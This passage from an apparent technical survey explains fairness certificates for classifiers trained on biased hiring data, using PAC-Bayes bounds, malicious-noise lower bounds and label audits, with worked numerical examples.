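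McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved bounds of this kind for any prior on any class, as an alternative to bounds based on the VC dimension. The version in McAllester (2003), *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1)].

Here R(Q) is the average true error of a classifier drawn from Q, R̂(Q) is its average training error, and m is the number of examples. Everything on the right-hand side is known after training.

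The PAC-Bayes guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong, whereas conclusions in ordinary Bayesian statistics are only as good as the prior. But a bad prior makes the bound loose, because the posterior has to move far from it to reach the good classifiers. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) shows that a strong guarantee is possible only if the prior gives enough weight to classifiers that perform well.

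The bound can also be useless. In *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Alquier (2021) considers a small neural network with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, trained on 10,000 images. If the prior gives every such network equal probability, the bound on the error rate is several times larger than 1. Alquier credits Dziugaite and Roy with obtaining the first informative bounds for deep networks in 2017, partly by training the network to make the bound itself small.

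### Why the prior has to come first

The proof of a slightly stronger bound takes three steps. It measures the distance between a training error r̂ and a true error r by

kl(r̂‖r) = r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)).

1. For one fixed rule, r̂ is usually close to r. Averaged over all possible samples, exp(m·kl(r̂‖r)) is at most 2√m.
2. The same limit holds if we also average over rules drawn from the prior, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average on the actual sample is at most 2√m/δ.
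3. For any quantity, the average under Q is at most KL(Q‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under π. Applying this to m·kl(r̂‖r) gives

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

This is Seeger's bound, with a constant that Maurer improved. Since kl(r̂‖r) is at least 2(r̂ − r)², Seeger's bound implies a version of McAllester's bound with better constants, in which the margin is √[(KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)].

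Step 2 fails if the employer adjusts the prior after looking at the sample. Step 3 holds for every posterior at once, so the learner can look at the data any number of times while choosing Q. A PAC-Bayes bound depends only on the final posterior. The bounds of Zamani and colleagues also depend on each earlier look at the data, including any used to decide when to stop.

### From an error rate to a fairness gap

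For equal opportunity, let R_A(Q) be the chance that the random classifier rejects a qualified member of group A, and R_B(Q) the same for group B. The gap is |R_A(Q) − R_B(Q)|. Upper bounds on the two rates only loosely limit this gap. If each rate is at most 30%, the gap could be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. To limit how much worse B is treated than A, the employer needs an upper bound on R_B(Q) and a lower bound on R_A(Q). Swapping the groups gives the bounds needed to limit how much worse A is treated.

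Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *PAC-Bayes and Fairness*, gave the first such result. The observed gap can differ from the true gap by no more than the two rates' errors combined, so they apply a PAC-Bayes bound to each group and add the margins. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true gap ≤ observed gap + √[(KL(Q‖π) + ln(4√m_A/δ))/(2m_A)] + √[(KL(Q‖π) + ln(4√m_B/δ))/(2m_B)],

where m_A and m_B are the numbers of recorded positives in each group. (The 4 replaces a 2 because each group gets half of δ.)

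Suppose the employer has a file like the 900-record one but 20 times as large, with 7,500 recorded positives in A and 500 in B. Take KL = 5 and δ = 0.05. The margin is 0.030 for A and 0.112 for B. If the observed gap is 0.03, adding both margins shows that the true gap is at most about 0.17.

Most of the slack comes from group B. Ten times as many positives in A would lower the certificate only to 0.15, while the same increase in B would lower it to 0.10. On the original file, with 375 positives in A and 25 in B, the two margins add up to 0.60, so even an observed gap of zero would certify only that the true gap is at most 0.60.

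### A prior that nobody can compute

Oneto and colleagues also try to keep KL small by choosing an unusual prior. It gives each classifier a weight proportional to

exp(−γ[true error + λ × true gap]),

and the posterior uses the same formula with the training error and observed gap. The parameter λ sets the importance of fairness, and γ sets how strongly both distributions favor good classifiers. Nobody can compute this prior, because it depends on the unknown population, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so the theorem allows it. The two distributions are close whenever training and true values are close, which lets Oneto and colleagues replace KL with an upper limit that the employer can compute. They developed the approach further, together with Shawe-Taylor, in *Randomized learning and generalization of fair and private classifiers* (2020).

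The limit on KL stays small only if γ is small. With the enlarged file, λ = 1 and an overall confidence of 95%, setting γ = 10 limits KL to about 4.4. But a classifier with the same gap as another and an error 10 percentage points higher then still gets 37% as much weight, so the posterior barely distinguishes between good and bad classifiers. Setting γ = 100 would fix this, but it raises the limit on KL to about 95 and the margin for group B alone to 0.32.

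### A tighter certificate

Bastian and colleagues (February 2026) apply Seeger's bound to each group instead of McAllester's. Seeger's bound is much tighter when a rate is close to 0 or 1, because sample averages vary less there and McAllester's bound does not account for this. In the worked example, suppose the classifier rejects 20% of A's recorded positives and 23% of B's. Seeger's bound, with the same δ for each group, puts A's true rate at no less than 17.6% and B's at no more than 33.2%, so the gap is at most 0.16 instead of 0.17. If the rejection rates were 2% and 5%, the same calculation would limit the gap to 0.10.

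An employer could also set half the records aside and measure the gap on them after training. With 3,750 positives from A and 250 from B in the held-out half, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.024 and 0.094, so an observed gap of 0.03 certifies a true gap of at most 0.15. This is slightly tighter than either PAC-Bayes certificate and needs no prior. However, it leaves the learner only 250 of B's positives to train on, and it is valid only for a classifier chosen without looking at the held-out half. PAC-Bayes bounds let the employer use every record for both training and certification, which is most valuable when a group is small.

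### Fair on average, unfair every time

A random mixture of classifiers can be certified as fair even when each classifier in it is very unfair. Bastian and colleagues give an example with two classifiers. In hiring terms, the first rejects every qualified person in group A and accepts every qualified person in group B, and the second does the opposite. Each has a gap of 1, the largest possible. A mixture that uses each half the time rejects 50% of qualified people in both groups, so its gap is zero.

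Whether the mixture is fair depends on how the employer uses it. Every qualified person has the same chance if the employer draws a new classifier for each application, but if it draws one and uses it for a whole year, that classifier rejects every qualified applicant from one group. The badly tuned run of the reduction, which alternated between rejecting all of B and rejecting all of A, produced a similar mixture.

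Random decisions are often unacceptable. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of a breast cancer diagnosis, which shouldn't change from one run to the next. The usual alternative is a majority vote, in which each classifier's vote is weighted by its posterior probability and the label with the most total weight is chosen.

Leblanc and Germain relate the error rate R(h) of any single classifier h to that of the mixture. Let e₁ be the mixture's average error on the cases that h gets wrong, and e₀ its average error on the cases that h gets right. Then

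R(Q) = e₁R(h) + e₀(1 − R(h)), so R(h) = (R(Q) − e₀)/(e₁ − e₀), provided e₁ and e₀ differ.

When a majority vote is wrong, at least half the weight is on wrong answers, so e₁ is at least 0.5. Since e₀ can't be negative, the vote's error is at most twice the mixture's. This classical result gives only an upper bound, but bounding a fairness gap also requires a lower bound. Bastian and colleagues obtain one from upper limits on e₀ and e₁.

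The posterior weights determine how useful these limits are. Suppose the mixture rejects exactly 20% of the qualified people in each group.

| Weights of the three classifiers | Lowest e₁ | Highest e₀ | Vote's possible rejection rate | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0% to 30% | 30 points |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% to 22% | 11 points |

These ranges would remain even with unlimited data, because they come from not knowing which classifiers err on the same examples. They shrink as the weight concentrates on fewer classifiers, but this usually increases KL. Bastian and colleagues find the limits in general by splitting the weights into two sets with totals as nearly equal as possible. The larger total is the smallest weight that can win a vote.

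### Training on the certificate

Since the bound holds for every posterior at once, a learner can search for the posterior with the best bound without invalidating it. Algorithms that do this are called self-bounding. Bastian and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ) × (bound on the error) + λ × (bound on the gap),

with λ between 0 and 1. Their algorithm first trains the random mixture by gradient descent. To get a deterministic vote, it then adjusts the weights in three ways, keeping each change only while the vote's own bound improves. It sets small weights to zero, shifts weight from the smallest to the largest, and scales all of them up. (Scaling helps for some families of posteriors, in which larger weights mean less randomness.)

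They tested this on the Adult census data, COMPAS, German credit records and the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), where the task is to predict who makes fewer than ten medical visits. Each classifier in the mixture was a decision stump, which compares one feature with one threshold. They held out 20% of the data for testing, averaged the results over five runs, and kept the model with the best fairness bound. The table shows results for the deterministic votes, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each cell gives the value on the test data, followed by the certified upper limit.

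| Dataset | Records | Error (%) | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 20.3 / 21.5 | 3.8 / 5.3 | 1.8 / 11.0 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 36.3 / 40.3 | 14.9 / 24.2 | 8.7 / 20.7 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 29.4 / 37.0 | 2.9 / 9.9 | 2.8 / 8.2 |
| MEPS | 15,839 | 15.1 / 21.9 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 2.3 / 35.4 |

The Adult results are the most impressive, though the equal opportunity certificate is much looser than the one for demographic parity. Equal opportunity depends on women with high incomes, who make up only about 1,400 of the 39,000 training records. On MEPS, which has the most features, the fairness certificates are too loose to be useful. Bastian and colleagues think this is because the weight adjustments are harder to apply with so many features.

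The German credit certificates are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that treats nearly everyone the same is easy to certify as fair. About 70% of the people in the data have good credit, so predicting good credit for everyone would be wrong about 30% of the time. The certified vote does little better, with an error rate of 29.4%.

The researchers compared their method with two baselines. The first minimises the 2019 bound of Oneto and colleagues. The printed tables give this baseline the smaller bounds, but the rows for the two random mixtures appear to be swapped. The researchers describe the new bounds as tighter or about as tight, as the theory predicts. The vote's bounds, which build on the new ones, are also very close to the smaller numbers on several datasets. If the rows are swapped, the new method certifies a demographic parity gap between men and women of at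 most 9.9 points on the German data, compared with 27.8 for the baseline. On COMPAS, where the chosen mixtures are close to random guessing, the two certificates are almost the same (12.9 and 13.0).

The second baseline, the 2020 method whose prior nobody can compute, had demographic parity gaps below 1 point in all eight tests. But its error rate was between 49% and 50% each time, little better than chance. A small γ would produce this pattern.

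Selecting models by their fairness bound alone can have a similar effect. On Adult, the selected random mixture had a demographic parity gap of 0.9 points between men and women, but an error rate of 42.6%. The deterministic vote had a gap of 3.8 points and less than half the error rate. An employer should decide how much error is acceptable before choosing the model with the smallest certified gap.

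### Which population the certificate covers

Like the earlier guarantees, a certificate computed from biased records applies to the biased distribution D′. Whether it also applies to the real applicants depends on the fairness criterion and the kind of bias.

If A's records are accurate, an equal opportunity certificate computed on the biased data also holds for the real applicants, with the same margins, whatever the values of β_POS and ν. It holds for the same reason that the constraint can recover h*. Under the combined bias model, every qualified member of B becomes a recorded positive with probability β_POS(1 − ν), regardless of their features x. B's recorded positives therefore have the same distribution of x as its qualified members, so any classifier, random mixture or majority vote accepts the same share of both.

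An accuracy certificate lacks this protection. In the enlarged file, the rule that follows h* in A and rejects everyone in B has a recorded error rate of 19.4%. With KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.9 points, so the certificate bounds the error at 21.4%, but the rule's error rate on the real applicants is 27.5%.

Demographic parity has the same problem when people are missing from the data. The best rule under parity on that file accepts everyone in B whom h* accepts and about 29% of the rest of B, which makes the recorded acceptance rates equal. The certificate then limits the gap to 6.9 points, but among the real applicants the rule accepts 64% of B and 50% of A, a gap of 14 points. If the only problem is wrong labels, a parity certificate remains valid because parity doesn't depend on labels.

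| Certificate | B's people missing at rates that depend on the label | B's positives mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Valid | Valid |
| Equalized odds | Valid | Not valid |
| Demographic parity | Not valid | Valid |
| Error rate | Not valid | Not valid |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because some of B's recorded negatives are really qualified. When people are only missing, the recorded negatives still represent B's unqualified people, and this makes it possible to repair the accuracy certificate. The error rate in B is

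(base rate) × (rejection rate among the qualified) + (1 − base rate) × (acceptance rate among the unqualified).

The employer can certify both error rates from the biased file, and then needs only the true base rate to bound the overall error. Suppose a classifier rejects 23% of B's 500 recorded positives and accepts 20% of its 2,500 recorded negatives. With KL = 5, the true rates are at most 34.2% and 25.2%. If half of B is qualified, the classifier's true error rate on B is at most about 30%. That figure depends on the assumed base rate, which the employer can't confirm from the file.

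The equal opportunity certificate also depends on the assumption that the bias is unrelated to features, which can't be confirmed from the file. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier example, 80% of B's qualified applicants with top grades are missing and nobody else is, but the file is 20 times as large. The learner's rule then has an observed gap of zero, and the certified limit on the true gap is 11.5 points. The true gap is 12.8 points, because the rule accepts about 93% of the qualified people in B and 80% in A. A larger file would lower the certified limit but leave the true gap unchanged.

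## When the bias follows no known pattern

Equal opportunity can recover h* only if group B's records went wrong in one of a few specific ways. But an employer might estimate from a spot check that about 1% of the records are wrong without knowing what caused the errors or which people they affect. The theory for this situation assumes that the errors are as damaging as they could be.

### The malicious noise model

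Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, a year after his paper on PAC learning, and Kearns and Li later worked out many of its consequences. Konstantinov and Lampert use this version:

1. Draw a clean file from the true distribution.
2. Mark each record independently with probability α, which is below one half.
3. Let an adversary replace the marked records with anything at all, including false features, groups and labels. The adversary knows the population, the learner and the rest of the file.

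The adversary could be a saboteur, but it can also represent the employer's ignorance of how the data was corrupted. A guarantee that holds for every possible replacement also holds for the one that occurred, whether the cause was careless typing, invented survey answers or a faulty database merge.

In an even stronger model, called nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole file and chooses which records to corrupt, instead of getting a random selection (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*).

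Without a fairness requirement, malicious noise does limited damage. If some rule in the class is perfect, ERM's error is at most about α/(1 − α), or 1% when α is 1%. No learner that returns a deterministic rule can guarantee a lower error. Blanc proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) that randomised rules can halve this error.

### Two populations, one file

Fairness is more fragile, because the adversary can put all the bad records into the smaller group. In a file of 10,000 records with α = 1%, about 100 are bad. If all 100 go into group B, they would make up 9% of its records when B is 10% of the applicants, and a third when B is 2%.

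Konstantinov and Lampert prove that this damage can be unavoidable. For any learner, there are a class of rules, a population and an adversary for which, with probability at least one half, the learner's demographic parity gap exceeds that of a better rule in the class by at least

α / (2·P_A·P_B·(1 − α)), up to a maximum of 1,

where P_A and P_B are the groups' shares of the population. The learner's error is also higher, by at least the smaller of α/(1 − α) and 2·P_A·P_B. More data doesn't help. For equal opportunity, the bound on the gap replaces P_A·P_B with the share of all applicants who are qualified members of B (as long as unqualified applicants aren't too rare). The table gives the unavoidable extra gap for α = 1%, assuming for equal opportunity that half of each group is qualified.

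| Group B's share of applicants | Demographic parity (points) | Equal opportunity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 2% | 25.8 | 50.5 |

The proof constructs two populations that the adversary can make look identical, much like the two-worlds example. Suppose B makes up 10% of applicants, and the file contains four types of people:

| Type | Records in the file |
|---|---|
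| 1 | 8,860 qualified members of A |
| 2 | 940 unqualified members of B |
| 3 | 50 qualified members of B, 50 unqualified members of A |
| 4 | 50 qualified members of B, 50 unqualified members of A |

In one population, the real type 3 applicants are the qualified members of B and the real type 4 applicants are the unqualified members of A. The adversary invented the other 100 records. In the other population, types 3 and 4 swap roles. The class contains only two rules, both of which accept type 1 and reject type 2. One rule accepts type 3 and rejects type 4, and the other does the opposite.

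Each rule is perfect for one population, but in the other it misclassifies 100 of the 9,900 real applicants and accepts everyone in A and nobody in B. The learner receives the same file in both cases, so for at least one population it picks the wrong rule at least half the time.

In this example even the perfect rule has a gap of 94.4 points, because almost everyone in A is qualified and almost nobody in B is. The wrong rule raises the gap to 100. The equal opportunity result is more worrying, because there the perfect rule has no gap, so the adversary creates all the unfairness.

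The example also depends on Konstantinov and Lampert's restriction to rules that ignore group membership. Among people of types 3 and 4 in both populations, the members of B are qualified and those of A are not, so a rule that used group membership could be perfect in both.

### Accurate but unfair

Konstantinov and Lampert show that an employer may not be able to detect the damage from a drop in accuracy either. If everyone in types 3 and 4 of the example were qualified, each rule would wrongly reject 50 real applicants, so both would have the lowest error in the class. But one would have a parity gap of 94.4 points and the other a gap of 100. The file again wouldn't show which is which, and even an accuracy test on perfect data couldn't distinguish between them.

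Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar result for equal opportunity, with a smaller bound. In the 1,000-applicant example, where A has three times as many qualified people as B, the unavoidable gap is 2.7 points instead of 4.0. If the groups have equally many qualified people, the bound is zero, though they suspect this is a weakness of their proof.

### Learners that match the bounds

Konstantinov and Lampert also give learners whose losses grow at the same rate as the lower bounds. One minimises the training error plus λ times the training gap. With enough data, its total of true error plus λ times true gap is within

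3α + 2λΔ, where Δ = 2α/(P_B/3 + α),

of the lowest possible.

Another learner keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and whose training gap is close to the smallest, then returns any one of them. If one rule in the class has both the lowest error and the smallest gap, the returned rule's error is at most about 6α higher and its gap is at most about 4Δ larger. The learner requires a value for α, which the employer could estimate by having someone verify a small random sample of the file.

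These bounds match only up to constant factors, and the constants are large. With α = 1% and group B making up 10% of applicants, 4Δ is 1.85, but no gap can exceed 1. The guarantee on the gap is informative only if α is below about P_B/21, or 0.5% in this case. The true worst case lies between the two bounds, so the results are much better at describing how the damage grows than at predicting its size.

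Discarding suspicious records may not help much. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras, 2025) found that defences against planted data also removed genuine records from minority groups, while methods that gave more weight to minority records also amplified planted ones. Both kinds of method relied on similar signs to pick out unusual records.

### What randomised rules change

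*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) gives a more optimistic analysis. It lets the learner modify any rule h in the class. With probability 1 − p, the modified rule follows h. Otherwise, it ignores the applicant's features and accepts with probability q. The learner can choose h, p and q separately for each group.

Suppose B makes up 10% of applicants and h* accepts half of each group. In a file of 10,000 records, 9,900 are genuine, including 990 from B. The adversary makes the 100 bad records look like members of B whom h* would accept. In this file, h* accepts 595 of the 1,090 records listed under B (54.6%) but only half of the other group's, so it fails demographic parity. If the only other rule in the class is "accept everyone", a learner that requires exact parity must choose it.

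With the enlarged class, the learner can follow h* but randomly reject 8.4% of the people in B whom h* accepts. This brings B's rate on the file back to 50% and affects only about 42 of the 9,900 genuine applicants. The adversary can distort a smaller group's rates more easily, but correcting them affects fewer people. These two effects cancel out, so the extra error is at most 2α/(1 − α), whatever the groups' sizes.

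Equal opportunity reduces accuracy more. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, h* is perfect, and the 100 bad records look like unqualified members of B but have positive labels. In the training data, h* accepts only 495 of B's 595 recorded positives (83%), compared with all of A's. To equalize these rates, the learner can reject 17% of the qualified people in A, which adds about 750 errors, or accept everyone in B, which adds 495. Even the option with fewer errors has an error rate of 5%, five times the share of bad records.

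Blum and colleagues show that, in general, the worst-case loss under equal opportunity grows as √α. It can't grow faster, because a group that makes up less than about √α of the data adds little error however the learner treats it, and the adversary can't move a larger group's rate by much more than √α.

The problem is worst when h* accepts almost all or almost none of the qualified applicants. If h* accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, as in the 1,000-applicant example, the same attack adds only about 1.2 percentage points of error.

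Under equalized odds, randomisation can't prevent a large loss of accuracy. If group B makes up at most a share α of the population, the adversary can add a copy of each of B's records with the opposite label. Every rule then accepts B's positives and negatives at the same rate in the corrupted data. To satisfy equalized odds, the learner must also accept A's positives and negatives at that rate, so if half of A is qualified, it misclassifies half of A.

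The table lists the extra error that an adversary can force under each criterion in Blum and colleagues' analysis.

| Criterion enforced on the file | Worst-case extra error |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Calibration: among people with a given score, that share is qualified in each group | At most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | A constant, however small α is |
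| Predictive parity: the same share of accepted people is qualified in each group | A constant |
| Minimax error: the worst-off group's error is as low as possible | A constant |
| Parity calibration: calibration, with each score equally common in both groups | A constant |

These rates allow the size of group B to vary with α. If 1% of the records were bad and group B made up 25% of the data, equalized odds would not force an error of 50%.

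Calibration does well because the learner can recalibrate each group's scores separately, so corruption in B doesn't affect A. But a small group can suffer serious harm even when the overall loss is low. The copying attack can leave everyone in B with a score of 50%, so the employer can't use the scores to tell who in B is qualified.

### Why the two results are compatible

Konstantinov and Lampert's learner must return a rule from a fixed class that ignores group membership, while Blum and colleagues' learner can use group membership and random decisions. Randomisation can help even with clean data. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which, under demographic parity, the best deterministic rule has an error of 1/2 and a randomised rule has an error of 3/8.

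Konstantinov and Lampert measure both the error and the fairness gap on the true population, while Blum and colleagues measure only the error there and require fairness on the corrupted data. In the parity example, the corrected rule accepts 50% of B's records but only 45.8% of B's real members, leaving a true fairness gap of 4.2 points.

Randomisation can't remove this kind of gap without making the rule much less useful. Suppose B has 1,090 records in the file, half of them strong applicants and half weak, and 100 of the records are bad. If the bad records are all strong, 45% of the real members are strong. If they are all weak, 55% are. A rule that accepts every strong applicant and no one else therefore has a true acceptance rate in B of either 45% or 55%. Whatever its rate in A, the gap between the groups is at least 5 points in one of the two cases.

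The earlier paper's main theorem gives a lower bound of about α on the extra error and a much larger one on the fairness gap. Blum and colleagues describe the paper as showing that the accuracy loss doesn't shrink with α, but the theorem doesn't state that. A learner that enforces exact parity within a small hypothesis class can still suffer such a loss, for example when the only alternative to h* is "accept everyone", so the improvement is real for that kind of learner.

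### When only the group labels are wrong

People sometimes misreport their group, and organisations often guess it. If the features and qualifications are correct and only the recorded groups are wrong, much stronger guarantees are possible.

In a 2019 model by Lamy and co-authors, each recorded group is a mixture of the true groups. Suppose 10% of the people recorded as A belong to B, and 10% of those recorded as B belong to A. If a rule ignores the recorded group, its demographic parity gap on the file is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true gap. A gap of zero on the file therefore means a true gap of zero, and to keep the true gap within 5 points, the employer should allow at most 4 points on the file.

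In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) let an adversary change the group labels on any records it chooses, up to a share η of the data. They measure fairness as the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest. If a rule accepts very few people from a group, the adversary can change this ratio a lot by relabeling a handful of them. Their learner therefore loosens the fairness limit slightly and requires every rule to accept a minimum number of people from each group.

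To set this minimum, the employer must know a number λ such that, under the best fair rule, accepted applicants from each group make up at least a share λ of all applicants. In the 1,000-applicant example, λ would be 12.5%. With enough data, the learner's error is within about 2η of the best fair rule's, and its ratio falls below the target τ by at most about 8ητ/(λ − 2η). If the target is 0.8, the guaranteed ratio is about 0.75 when η is 0.1%, but only 0.19 when η is 1%. Celis and colleagues prove that without a known λ, no learner can usefully guarantee both accuracy and fairness for most common classes, however small η is.

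The method did better in experiments than these guarantees suggest. On simulated data with 5% of the group labels changed, its accuracy stayed above 99%, while a method designed for random errors fell from 100% to 80%. On the COMPAS data, with 3.5% of the gender labels changed, it raised the ratio from 0.80 to at least 0.91 under two kinds of attack, but its accuracy fell considerably, from 67% to about 60%.

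*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) concerns fairness in how well a model ranks people from different groups. It assumes a limit on how far the true groups can differ from the recorded ones, and tightens the fairness constraint so that it also holds for the true groups.

*FairSplit* (2026) tests its method on celebrity photographs with random errors in the group labels. With correct labels, the method reduced the demographic parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. Flipping 10% of the group labels left a gap of 28.3 points, and flipping 30% removed the benefit entirely. One likely reason is that the flips made the groups look more alike, while the researchers kept the training settings the same.

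### Is the worst case a good guide to historical bias?

Malicious noise with a small α doesn't cover bias that targets one group, as historical bias usually does. The employer who mislabeled 40% of B's qualified people produced only 50 wrong labels among 1,000 applicants, or 5%. But an adversary who controls a random 5% of the records could change the records of only about 6 of B's 125 qualified people. Reproducing this employer's file would require α = 40%. The 900-record file would require 78%, which the model doesn't allow.

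Nasty noise does cover both files, at rates of 5% and about 10%. Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds still apply, because a nasty adversary is stronger than a malicious one, and Celis and colleagues extend their own guarantees to this model. For accuracy alone, Blanc and colleagues show that an efficient learner that works for every population and has error ε under malicious noise at rate α can be turned into one with error of about ε(1 − α) + α under nasty noise.

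But a worst-case analysis that covers a bias may still predict its effect poorly. If qualified members of B make up 12.5% of applicants, the lower bound on the worst-case equal opportunity gap is 43 points at the rate needed to cover the bias in the 900-record file. Yet with unlimited data containing the bias assumed for that file, learning with the equal opportunity constraint returns h*, which has no gap.

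The difference comes partly from the direction of the errors. The attack on equal opportunity adds unqualified members of B with positive labels, whereas a prejudiced manager would give qualified members of B negative labels. But direction isn't the full explanation, because in the earlier example where only B's top-grade applicants were missing, the bias was one-sided and enforcing equal opportunity still produced a bad rule.

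Limiting what the adversary can change may be enough to restore recovery. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents a theorem by Sloan about an adversary who can change only the labels of a random share of the records. If the class is finite and contains a perfect rule, any share below one half is harmless given enough data, and the learner needs no more data than it would for purely random errors. Label bias against B is a special case of this kind of corruption. The result agrees with Blum and Stangl's threshold for ordinary ERM, a flip rate of one half when h* is perfect.

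The safest constraint also depends on the assumed pattern of bias. An employer with good reason to believe the bias is one-sided and unrelated to applicants' features should still prefer equal opportunity. But an employer who knows only that some records are wrong should be wary of enforcing exact equalized odds on a small group, because a few dozen bad records could determine how the classifier treats everyone else.

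## Checking the result when the test data are biased too

Employers usually test a classifier on records held back from training. If those records come from the same biased file, the wrong rule can score better. The table compares h* with the unconstrained learner's choice, which follows h* in group A and rejects everyone in group B. Both are tested on the 900-record file, which is missing four in five of group B's qualified people.

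| | Unconstrained rule | h* |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 900 biased records | 175 (19.4%) | 180 (20.0%) |
| Errors on the 1,000 real applicants | 275 (27.5%) | 200 (20.0%) |
| Equal opportunity gap, on the file and in reality | 80 points | 0 points |

In the file, closing an 80-point gap lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. For the real applicants, closing it raises accuracy by 7.5 points. The gap measured from the file is correct, because B's recorded positives still represent its qualified people, but the measured change in accuracy is wrong.

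A larger biased test set makes the wrong rule more likely to score better. The two rules disagree only about the members of B whom h* accepts, who make up 5% of the records. The unconstrained rule scores better on about three in four held-out samples of 900 records, and on 99% of samples of 9,000.

The unconstrained rule also scores better on biased test data as the bias gets heavier. Rejecting everyone in B is wrong for half of the real group, but for only 17% of B's records if four in five positives are missing, and 9% if nine in ten are. Akpinar and colleagues saw something similar with a method that removes correlations between group membership and the other features. As they added bias, the method's accuracy seemed to improve on biased data but hardly improved on clean data.

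Many published comparisons of fairness methods could have this problem. *ABCFair* (2024) tested several methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels, training every model on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a benchmark with biased labels can rank methods backwards. This evidence comes from only one dataset, though few others have both kinds of label.

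### A small audit with trustworthy labels

The most direct check is to find out the true labels of a random sample of real applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on n people is within t of the true rate with 95% confidence if

n ≥ ln(40) / (2t²).

For a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the employer needs to audit 185 members of group B. The employer would find error rates of around 20% for h* and 50% for the unconstrained rule, a gap easily wide enough to tell them apart.

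To choose between the rules, the employer can audit just the people on whom they disagree. Suppose 16 of 20 such people turn out to be qualified. If the rules were equally accurate, the chance of a result at least this favourable to h* would be less than 1%. Checking equal opportunity takes more audits because only qualified people count, and the employer would have to audit about 370 members of B to find 185 of them.

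The sample must come from the people who apply, not from the 900-record file. Rechecking the file's labels helps only if some of them are wrong, and here they are all correct. An expert who rechecked them would still prefer the unconstrained rule.

The mix of people in the test sample also affects measured fairness. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) measured the fairness of eight methods based on large language models, first on 512 test cases with balanced groups and labels, then on a random test set. On the random set, the demographic parity gap was 138% larger on average and the equal opportunity gap 50% larger. Balancing the labels hides differences in base rates, which explains the first increase. The second is harder to explain, because rebalancing shouldn't change a fixed classifier's true equal opportunity gap. Part of it may be noise from the small number of positives in the disadvantaged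 group.

An audit against the wrong labels can even reverse the diagnosis. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a technique that flags labels a trained model confidently disagrees with, using biased labels that left out the edges of objects. The technique indicated that the biased outlines covered too little, but that the correct outlines covered too much, because the model had learned to draw objects too small.

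A small trusted sample could also go into training. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide how much weight each ordinary training record gets. But the trusted records can't then serve as an independent test. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends saving scarce, carefully labeled data on disadvantaged groups for evaluation, which seems right for an employer with only a few hundred such records.

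### Adding bias to clean data

Researchers who lack trustworthy labels can take a dataset, treat it as clean, add a known bias to the training part and test on the untouched part. Wick, Panda and Tristan did this in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using synthetic datasets and COMPAS reoffending records whose labels they corrupted. In one version of COMPAS, they first dropped records until the two groups had equal base rates.

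When the base rates were equal, the fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower on the biased labels but scored higher on the true ones, and their advantage grew with the label bias. When the base rates differed, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it only when the bias was heavy. These results fit the theory, in which a constraint helps if the best rule satisfies it or if the bias reduces accuracy more than the constraint does.

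Wick and colleagues then made positive examples from the disadvantaged group scarcer in the training data. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data overcompensated and favoured that group, as the theory predicts for demographic parity when qualified people are missing. A third method avoided the problem by measuring parity on a large unlabeled sample with nobody missing. For an employer, that sample could be the full list of applicants.

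One of the two overcompensating methods was reweighing, which chooses weights that make the label independent of the group. *How to be fair?* (2024) interprets the same results differently, concluding that reweighing handles selection bias but fails against label bias. Part of the disagreement may be about the goal. In the running example, weights restore the right decisions under label bias, but not the true probabilities.

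Akpinar and colleagues tested the recovery theorem more directly in 2022. Their simulations with up to 30,000 training records, described earlier, confirmed that equalized odds can undo missing positives if there is enough data. They then broke the theorem's assumptions one at a time, still with 30,000 records and a best rule that was wrong 40% of the time:

- With unequal base rates (80% in A and 50% in B) and 40% of B's positives missing, the trained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of group B.
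- With 99% of B missing regardless of label, agreement in B was 69%. The theorem predicts full recovery here, but it assumes unlimited data, and only about 60 of B's records were left.
- With one of the three features blanked out for everyone in B, agreement fell to 64%. The theorem doesn't cover damaged features.
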